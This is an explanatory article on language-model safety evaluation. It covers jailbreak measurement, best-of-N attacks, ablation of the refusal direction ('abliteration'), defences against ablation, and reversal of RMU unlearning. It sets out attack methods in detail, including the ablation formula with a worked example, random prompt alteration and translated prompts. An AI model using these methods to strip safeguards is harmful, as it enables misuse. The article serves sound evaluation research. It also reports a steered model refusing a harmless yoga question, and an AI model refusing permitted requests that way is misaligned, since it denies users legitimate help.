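# Safety interventions for language models that failed under stronger follow-up tests

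## How a safety claim about a language model is tested

A safety intervention is a change that developers make to a language model, or to its training, to reduce harmful behaviour or harmful knowledge. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests and editing it to remove its detailed knowledge of pathogens. Researchers who propose an intervention usually publish a test of it, in which they attack the model with and without the change and compare how often the attacks succeed. Several interventions did very well on their first test but much worse under stronger attacks.

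### Training, weights and activations

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The model turns each token of the input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which uses the weights to compute a new vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. The model computes new activations for each text it processes.

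The model's last layer gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. It can always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding or temperature 0, or it can pick at random according to the probabilities. With random picking, a chatbot may refuse a question once and answer it the next time.

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, from which it learns many kinds of knowledge, some of it dangerous. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small dataset. Fine-tuning on sample conversations produces a model that follows instructions. Refusal training is more fine-tuning, on harmful requests paired with refusals or with ratings that favour refusing. It makes the model more likely to refuse inputs that resemble the harmful requests in the training data, but it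 does not necessarily remove the dangerous knowledge or guarantee a refusal when a harmful request is worded in an unfamiliar way. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse.

### What the attacker can see, change and spend

The claim that a model is "robust to jailbreaks" is too vague to test until somebody says which attackers it covers. A threat model specifies what an attacker can see and change, and what resources the attacker has. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists what a threat model should specify, including whether the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights, training data and training method, and whether the attacker can query the model.

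A person typing into a commercial chatbot has black-box access, meaning they see only the model's outputs. White-box access adds the weights, internal activations and gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each number in the input or the weights would change the probability of a chosen output, so an attacker with gradients can search systematically instead of guessing. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights has white-box access and can also fine-tune it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds an intermediate setting in which the attacker sees the probabilities behind each output but no other internals.

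How much computation an attacker should be allowed is more contentious. Athalye and his co-authors see no point in setting a modest limit, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues also give their attackers large resources, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much harder it makes an attack. That is the right standard for a claim of robustness. A developer worried about casual misuse may still care how much harder an attack becomes, so the resources an attack used are worth reporting either way.

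Attacks also differ in whether they are tailored to the defence. A static attack is fixed in advance, such as a published list of jailbreak prompts that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Nasr and colleagues object that tests of language-model defences have mostly used old prompt lists or general-purpose search algorithms run with little compute. Their own adaptive attacks got past all twelve defences they retested.

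### Attack success rate and the judge

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. A judge decides whether each answer is harmful. The judge is usually another language model, since a large test produces more answers than people can read.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, tried to standardise all this. Before them, research groups used different requests, different judges and different answer lengths, and nobody could compare the results. HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone and 110 involving images, with a fixed procedure for scoring. For a behaviour y, an attack g and a target model f, the success rate is

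ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the inputs that the attack produces, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to one of them, and c is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

For most behaviours, the judge is a fine-tuned copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B. It agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 69.9% for an older method that mainly looks for signs of refusal. Under its instructions, a clear attempt counts as a success, even if the model writes code with errors. This separates a model's safeguards from its competence, and means the success rate measures compliance, not whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm.

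A judge's errors do not simply average out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through the arithmetic. Let r be the true success rate, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The measured rate will then be, on average,

t × r + f × (1 − r).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected measurements are 46% for the first system (t = 0.76, f = 0.16) and 60% for the second (t = 0.90, f = 0.30), because the judge makes different mistakes on each. The formula matters most for a defence that seems to work very well, because when r is close to zero, most of the measured rate comes from f, the judge's false alarms.

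### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt to get a harmful request past a defence succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A defence that stops 95% of attempts therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of failing at least once in 20 attempts.

Some published comparisons are misleading because they allowed one attack more attempts than another. One study reported 89% success for a new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack had 392 answers per request in which to find a success, while the established one had a single answer. They also put each request, unaltered, to a smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times at a high temperature, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best specialised jailbreak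 in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so their scores are not closely comparable, but the small gap raises the question of how much the specialised jailbreak added.

Attacks succeed more often when they are allowed more attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used only black-box access to a model. They repeatedly altered each of 159 HarmBench requests at random, for example by scrambling letters or changing capitals, until the model gave an answer they judged harmful. On Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. The rate rose to 41% with 100 altered versions of each request and to 78% with 10,000.

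Those figures do not follow the simple formula. If every attempt had the same 0.6% chance of success, practically every request would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Real attempts may not be independent. At temperature 0, a repeated request gets much the same answer each time, and Hughes and colleagues found that 500 repetitions at that setting added very little. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), repeated draws are separate attempts only if there is randomness in how the attacker writes the prompt or in how the target responds. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct answers the attempts produced. Dependence can also help an attacker who reads each refusal and rewrites the next prompt accordingly.

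Requests also differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time on half the requests in a test and never on the other half. The average is still 5% per attempt, as before, but 20 attempts per request now produce at least one success on only 44% of the requests, and more attempts can't raise that figure above 50%. A failed first attempt is evidence that the request is in the half that never succeeds.

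The average can also understate the danger when the sample is small. A request that fails in all 100 attempts might still succeed once in 500. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this error by using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Predictions that took each request's observed rate at face value were off by 12 percentage points on average. Assuming instead that the requests' hidden success chances followed a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, cut the error to 1.7 points. The paper also reports that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text alteration did worse than a rival attack at one attempt and better at fifteen.

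Such curves are less certain to hold at untested budgets. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to theirs, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. This dispute does not affect the measured rates.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a model that never produces anything harmful will appear to fail on 64% of requests after 20 attempts at each. For this reason, Hughes and colleagues read every flagged answer themselves.

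### What a successful or a failed attack proves

Athalye and his co-authors point out that an attacker needs only one working method to show that a defence can fail, whereas a defender has to show that no method works. A single success within the stated threat model therefore refutes a general claim of robustness. A failed attack does not prove that the defence is strong, because the attacker may have used a poor search method, stopped too early or aimed at the wrong target.

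HarmBench shows how narrow a good result can be. The paper trained a model against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a string of characters to append to a request. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against this model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. The improvement was smaller against attacks that worked differently from GCG.

Some checks can help show whether an attack failed because it was weak or because the defence was strong. Athalye and colleagues recommend checking whether black-box attacks beat white-box ones, which should not happen, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. It is equally suspicious if random guessing succeeds where a gradient search fails, or if allowing much larger changes to the input brings no more success. Passing these checks makes a safety claim more believable but does not prove it. A single jailbreak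 refutes the claim that no attack works, but not the more modest claim that the intervention makes attacks rarer or harder to carry out.

### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers learned much of this from image classifiers, which are programs that label images. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Many groups published defences against such images, and other researchers soon broke those defences.

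Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradients useless, typically through randomness or a step that cannot be differentiated, so a gradient search failed to find adversarial images that still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, each under the threat model set out in the defence's own paper. One defence had reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack reduced that to 30%, lower than the same classifier achieved with only standard adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples. Adversarial training was one of the two defences whose claims survived.

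Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen more defences and circumvented all of them. By their account, the share of defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Almost all of the thirteen had been tested this way, but often with an attack reused from earlier work and not adapted to the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. It does show that a report of adaptive testing is weak evidence for a defence unless readers know how hard the testers tried to break it.

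### Three ways a result can shrink

A later test can undercut an earlier one by using a better attack, a wider threat model or a better measure, and each of these affects the original claim differently.

A follow-up test can use a better attack under the same threat model, in which the attacker has no more access than in the original evaluation but uses it more skilfully. Both image-classifier studies used this approach. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) also did so, improving an attack already used in the defence's original evaluation. If such an attack succeeds, the original claim was wrong.

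A wider threat model gives the attacker new abilities, such as fine-tuning a model that was originally tested only with prompts. The original claim may still be true but offer little reassurance to anyone who plans to publish the weights. Athalye and colleagues ask researchers to state when they have changed the threat model, so that nobody mistakes the result for a refutation.

The last possibility is that the test never measured the property in the claim. Chouldechova and colleagues looked through 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large jailbreak study and found questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence of danger. A test can also understate danger, as when a model scores badly on a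 multiple-choice test of knowledge that it could still supply if asked differently.

The number of attempts is the most common reason it can be hard to tell whether a follow-up test widens the original threat model or uses a better attack within it. A hundred tries per request widen the threat model if the original paper claimed robustness to a single try, but they are just a better attack if it claimed robustness to anyone with black-box access. Many papers never state a number, so readers argue about which claim was made.

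## Refusal training undone by removing one direction

Models trained to refuse harmful requests do well on the simplest test, which is to ask them plainly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested thirteen chat models with published weights on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 plainly worded harmful requests in ten categories, including malware, fraud and physical harm. The models refused nearly all of them. The researchers then disabled most of that refusal by deleting the component of the models' activations along a single direction, without rewording the requests or training the models further.

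### How directional ablation works

The attack is based on the common hypothesis that language models represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations. A direction is a list of numbers, the same length as an activation, and an activation can point along it strongly, weakly or not at all.

To look for a direction that controls refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the few tokens after the instruction, which are part of the chat template, the fixed text that separates the user's turn from the model's. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not started its reply. They then subtracted the average activations on the harmless instructions from the average on the harmful ones. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one request, so the difference mainly reflects what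 the harmful requests share and the harmless ones lack.

Repeating this at every layer and template token gives many candidate directions. The researchers tested them on a separate set of requests and chose one per model. Removing the chosen direction had to suppress refusal while leaving the model's behaviour on harmless requests almost unchanged, and adding it had to cause refusal. They excluded candidates from the last layers, where removing a direction might only stop the model from writing the words that open a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

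Directional ablation removes an activation's component along the chosen direction. If h is the activation and r is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

h' = h − (r·h)r

where r·h is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. It measures how much of r the activation contains.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with r = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0). Then r·h = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 3, so the part to remove is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which leaves h' = (3.2, −2.4). The dot product of r with h' is 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0, so nothing along r is left, and everything at right angles to r is unchanged. The activation (6.2, 1.6), which is h with more of r added, also becomes (3.2, −2.4). Later layers now receive the same activation in both cases, so if the amount of r was what triggered refusal, it can no longer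 do so.

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and every token, so that no layer could reintroduce it. They also showed that a single change to the weights has exactly the same effect. This change produces an ordinary model file that anyone can run or share, and the practice is now called "abliteration". Researchers have since used ablation against models edited to forget hazardous knowledge and against safeguards meant to resist tampering.

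The researchers also ran the test in reverse. They added the difference between the two averages, at its original length, to the activations at one layer while the models handled 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The reverse test matters because damage to a model could also stop it from refusing, but would not explain why adding the direction makes it refuse harmless requests.

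### Refusal and safety scores, before and after

The thirteen models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. The refusal score is the share of answers containing a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a Meta model built to detect harmful content, classed as safe. On Llama 3 8B, removing the direction cut the refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

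The two scores differ because an answer without a refusal can be harmless. When the researchers asked an ablated Llama 3 70B for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round. An answer can also be harmful despite containing a refusal. An ablated Qwen 72B, for example, opened with a refusal and then gave a harmful outline. The safety score better reflects what an attacker gains, and by that score about 85% of the answers from Llama 3 8B were unsafe.

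Six of the models also appear in HarmBench, the standardised test described earlier. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, on HarmBench's 159 standard requests. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation.

| Model | Unmodified, with system prompt | Ablated, with system prompt | Ablated, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
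| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama 2's system prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's is a single generic sentence. This difference doesn't fully explain the gap, since giving Llama 2's prompt to the ablated Qwen 7B lowered the success rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Llama 2 seems to be more sensitive to system prompts in general. Across twelve system prompts, the ablated Llama 2 7B's success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen 7B's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

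Anyone who can ablate a model can also leave out its system prompt, so the last column is the relevant one for this attacker. The column before it shows that written instructions could still make the ablated Llama 2 models withhold most harmful answers, so ablation had not destroyed every mechanism those models have for refusing requests.

Ablation only slightly reduced the models' general ability. On five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, scores fell by less than one percentage point on average, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise. The exceptions were Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Qwen 7B fell from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 56.8 to 54.8 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Yi 34B lost a little over a point on MMLU and on a test of common-sense reasoning.

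Scores on a sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all thirteen models. Its questions invite popular misconceptions, and many touch on conspiracy theories or stereotypes, where a good answer looks somewhat like a refusal. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the ablated version offered possible motives for a cover-up.

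Arditi and colleagues estimate that the attack costs under $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion weights, and it needs no examples of harmful answers. Earlier methods could also remove refusal from open models. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 243 harmful requests with harmful answers, which brought its refusal score to 0.00 and its safety score to 0.08, slightly lower than ablation did. They concluded that their method lowers the barrier to misuse only marginally. Its larger contribution was to show how far refusal training had changed the models internally.

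### What tests of the output could not show

A tester who sees only answers cannot distinguish a model that cannot help with a harmful request from one that can help but refuses. Both would have scored about 0.95 on JailbreakBench. Ablation separates the two cases because it deletes one component of the model's activations and adds no knowledge. If the model then gives harmful answers, it could already produce them.

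The models kept nearly all of their measured ability on the benchmarks after refusal was removed, so refusal was separable from the rest of what they had learned. If refusal training had tied caution to everything the models knew, removing the caution should have damaged that knowledge.

Arditi and colleagues also examined four base models, meaning models not yet fine-tuned for chat. Base models don't refuse harmful requests. But harmful requests, unlike harmless ones, already produced activations along the direction that controls refusal in the corresponding chat model. The researchers infer that refusal training repurposed an existing feature to trigger refusal. That would help explain why the training is so easy to undo, though comparing activations in four models provides only suggestive evidence.

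The original result still stands, since the thirteen models did refuse plain harmful requests. Ablation requires access to the weights, which the original tests did not assume an attacker had. Users with only black-box access can't edit a model's activations, so the attack provides little evidence about how well a hosted model resists them. Arditi and colleagues also warn that their finding may not hold for leading proprietary models or for models larger than those they tested.

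Some evidence suggests that attacks through the prompt exploit the same weakness. Arditi and colleagues studied a nonsense string that makes Qwen 1.8B comply when appended to a harmful request. With the string attached, the refusal direction was about as weak in the model's activations as it is on harmless requests. A random string of the same length had no such effect. The parts of the model that normally write the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the appended string. The researchers studied only one string on one small model and do not claim to explain jailbreaks in general.

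### How much of the "single direction" claim survives

The finding that removing one well-chosen direction is enough to disable most refusals of harmful requests has held up in the models tested so far. Later work contradicts the stronger claims that refusal has only one such direction or that this direction is the model's representation of harm, either of which a reader might infer from the paper's title.

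Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages. Their search rewards a direction if adding it produces refusals and removing it produces answers to harmful requests, and penalises it if removing it changes the answers to harmless requests. Ablating the resulting directions jailbroke models about as well as ablating those found by Arditi's method, with fewer side effects. On Gemma 2 9B, ablating the averaged direction cut the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised one cut it to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was on average about 40% smaller with the optimised direction. Part of the damage Arditi and colleagues measured therefore came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

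Wollschläger and colleagues used the same search to look for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations, without negative amounts, of several vectors at right angles to one another. With two vectors, it is the quarter of a plane between them. The researchers tested each cone by ablating 256 directions drawn from it at random. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the sampled directions worked badly as the number of dimensions rose, especially in small models.

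Several directions might still reflect the same mechanism, even if they are perpendicular, because a model's layers are not linear. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction could weaken another, perpendicular to it, in later layers. They therefore adopted a stricter condition, under which two directions are independent only if ablating either one leaves the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly met this condition and still removed refusals far more often than random directions did.

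Each additional independent direction had a weaker effect than the last, but the effects added up. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together produced more harmful answers than removing the single averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions from different layers did not. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, though the search was not wholly independent of the earlier work, because the sample answers that guided it came from models in which the researchers had already removed or added the averaged direction.

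Five dimensions are also very few compared with the 1,536 in the activations of the smallest Qwen model in the study. An attacker still needs to remove only a small part of the model, so the cones are little evidence that refusal is spread too widely to remove.

Arditi and colleagues left open what the direction represents, noting that it might stand for refusal or for something like "harm" or "danger". In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found two signals at different places in the text. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the chat template, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Even when a model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the earlier token still grouped with those for harmful requests. Leaving out the template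 tokens after the instruction lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request can cause a refusal, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Removing the refusal direction from a harmful request did not make the model call it harmless. The pattern held in the three models tested, each with seven or eight billion weights.

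On this evidence, an ablated model can still have an internal signal that a request is harmful, but the signal no longer leads to a refusal. Fine-tuning also seems to leave the signal in place. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the signal barely changed. The paper proposes using the signal to detect harmful requests. A company that hosts a model could run such a detector, but someone running their own copy of the weights could switch it off.

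In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found a similar disconnection using only translated prompts, a method open to any user with black-box access. They put harmful requests to three small chat models in 18 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with about 8% of them on average in the languages with the most training data, such as English and Spanish, and with over 70% in languages with much less, such as Swahili and Yoruba. In the middle of the range, which includes Hindi and Swahili, a simple classifier could still tell harmful from harmless requests from the model's activations, even where the model often answered the harmful ones. The study counted any answer that its judge did not class as a refusal as compliance, so some of those answers may have been useless.

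A third complication is that models refuse for many reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories of refusal. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that are incomplete, exceed the model's abilities or treat it as a person. In Gemma 2 9B the directions were clearly distinct. The cosine similarity between two of them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

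Despite this, adding almost any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues tried them on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. At the strengths reported, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones whichever direction the researchers added. The style of the refusal varied with the direction. The direction from humanising requests made the model stress that it was not human, and the one from incomplete requests made it say tersely that it didn't understand. Refusal rates this close to 100% have little room to differ, so by themselves they are weak evidence of a common mechanism. However, the researchers also reported the same trade-off at weaker strengths, with some of the non-safety directions taking effect a little more gradually.

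Removing the directions gave less uniform results. On a shared pool of harmful prompts that the models had refused, ablating the direction from a single category turned 0% to 14% of refusals into answers on Gemma 2 9B, 14% to 39% on Llama 3 8B, and 1% to 74% on Qwen 7B. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories turned 81% of refusals into answers on Gemma, 70% on Llama and 87% on Qwen. The paper also reports that removing a safety-derived direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the shared-pool results, where ablating its core safety direction turned only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers.

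The mixture's success fits the earlier result from Arditi and colleagues, whose direction was also a mixture, averaged over harmful instructions from several datasets. A single direction can disable refusal across many topics if it comes from a broad enough sample, but one computed from a narrow sample may fail.

### Training that makes refusal harder to remove

If refusal is easy to remove because it is concentrated in one direction, developers might try to spread it out. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that it is concentrated because chat models give short, nearly identical refusals whatever the request. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for it. They then fine-tuned three small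 models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

They then ablated the original and the retrained models and asked each one 550 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage each model refused, according to a judge model.

| Model | Original, before ablation | Original, after | Extended refusal, before ablation | Extended refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
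| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

Retraining lowered MMLU scores by between 0.6 and 1.3 points. Ablation then hurt two of the retrained models more than their originals. Llama 2 7B lost a further 4.6 points on MMLU and Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 5.2, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 for the original versions. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the models' general abilities. A defender would want this, because removing refusal then leaves the attacker with a worse model.

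The attack in this test was partly adaptive. The researchers recomputed the candidate directions from each retrained model and chose the one that reduced refusal most while keeping at least 70% of the answers coherent. But they removed only one direction at a time, from a model trained specifically to spread refusal over several. The natural next attack would remove several together, as Wollschläger and colleagues had done on Gemma 2 2B in a paper released three months earlier. An attacker could also use gradients to find a better direction, or fine-tune the model instead. The result supports the claim that extended refusals resist the standard one-direction attack, but not the abstract's broader claim that the training "neutralizes" abliteration.

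Some of the protection may also come from the additional safety training rather than the longer format, because the main comparison is with the original chat models, not with models that received the same amount of extra training on short refusals. The judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so it could count a garbled answer as safe even if it wasn't a refusal. After ablation, about 11% of the retrained Llama 2's answers were incoherent.

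Defences of this kind need a separate training run for every version of a model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) criticises most earlier work for this and proposes editing the weights of a finished model instead. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) similarly proposes an edit that obscures the refusal direction, making it hard for an attacker to extract. The approach resembles the image-classifier defences that Athalye and his co-authors broke, which hid useful gradients from the attacker without removing the weakness. A convincing test would therefore include attackers who know about the edit and search for the direction using methods other than averaging.

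Disguising the refusal direction, even perfectly, protects a model only if it is done before the model's first release. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* acknowledges that an attacker who has the original weights can ignore the protected version and ablate the original. The method therefore cannot protect the thirteen models that Arditi and colleagues tested, because their weights are already public.

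## Hazardous-knowledge unlearning reversed by brief fine-tuning

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, where an attacker who disables the refusal can still reach it. Unlearning means editing a trained model to remove specified knowledge. If the edit works, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge because the model no longer has it. Li, Pan and colleagues made this argument in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method, RMU, that brought models' scores on the test close to chance. Other researchers then recovered most of the lost score by training an RMU model on ten documents about other areas of biology.

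An ideal unlearned model would be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) sets out more practical criteria: the model should lose access to the harmful information and keep most of its general abilities, and nobody should be able to recover the information by fine-tuning, examining activations or any other means. Refusal training already handles plain questions without much damage to general ability, so the advantage of unlearning depends on preventing recovery.

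### The WMDP benchmark

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

Publishing real weapons knowledge would help attackers, so the questions cover material that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. The writers also removed questions they judged too sensitive, and Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Zephyr 7B, a chat model with published weights, scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions as a proxy.

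The model does not have to write an answer. The scoring software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the highest as its choice. A model that would refuse in conversation can therefore still score well. Guessing gives 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4.

By this formula, Zephyr's biology score of 63.7% before unlearning corresponds to knowing about 52% of the answers, and its score of 31.2% afterwards corresponds to about 8%. The formula is only a rough guide, because a model with partial knowledge can rule out some options.

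Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan. The inference from a low score is reasonable for an ordinary model but much less reliable for one edited to score badly, because the edit may have removed the knowledge or only stopped the model from using it on questions that look hazardous.

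### How RMU works

The WMDP paper has two versions, which use different methods. The first presented CUT, which pushed the model's activations on hazardous text along a vector computed by subtracting expert-like activations from novice-like ones. Li and colleagues later found that CUT worked because it made the activations much larger, and that the direction hardly mattered. The later version replaced CUT with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which uses a random direction and performs equally well. The formulas below and the results of the first evaluation come from the later version, except for results where the text names CUT.

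RMU needs a forget set, made of texts containing knowledge the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, made of texts on which the model should stay unchanged. The biology forget set consisted of the scientific papers that the WMDP questions were based on, and the cybersecurity forget set consisted of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. Training did not use the questions themselves. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set rather than the harmless general biology papers they had also collected, because RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set.

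Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which here has two parts. The forget loss is

L_forget = average over forget-set texts of (1/n) Σ ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

where n is the number of tokens in a text, the sum runs over those tokens, and M(t) is the model's activation for token t at one chosen layer. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which stays the same throughout training, and c sets how far away the target is. The double bars with the square mean the squared distance between two vectors. Reducing this loss moves every activation on hazardous text towards the same useless target, c·u.

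The retain loss is

L_retain = average over retain-set texts of (1/n) Σ ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

where M₀(t) is the activation that the original model computes for the same token. It penalises any change on harmless text. RMU minimises the weighted sum

L = L_forget + α × L_retain.

For Zephyr 7B, Li and colleagues set c to 6.5 and the weight α to 1,200. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with u = (0.6, 0.8), so that the target c·u is (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token with activation (1, 0) adds (1 − 3.9)² + (0 − 5.2)² = 35.45 to the forget loss, which training can reduce to zero by moving the activation to the target. If a harmless token's activation drifts from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the squared distance is only 0.01, but multiplying by α makes the penalty 12. Training therefore moves the activations for hazardous text a long way while barely changing those for harmless text.

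RMU computes this loss at one fairly early layer and changes weights only in that layer and the two before it, leaving the later layers' weights unchanged. On hazardous text, those later layers receive a large vector unrelated to the question, and the model writes gibberish.

### The first evaluation

The table gives the percentage accuracy of three models before and after RMU. MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, measures how much general ability the models lost through the edit.

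| Model | WMDP-Bio, before | WMDP-Bio, after | WMDP-Cyber, before | WMDP-Cyber, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 | 31.2 | 44.0 | 28.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 | 30.7 | 49.7 | 29.0 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 | 34.0 | 52.0 | 30.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

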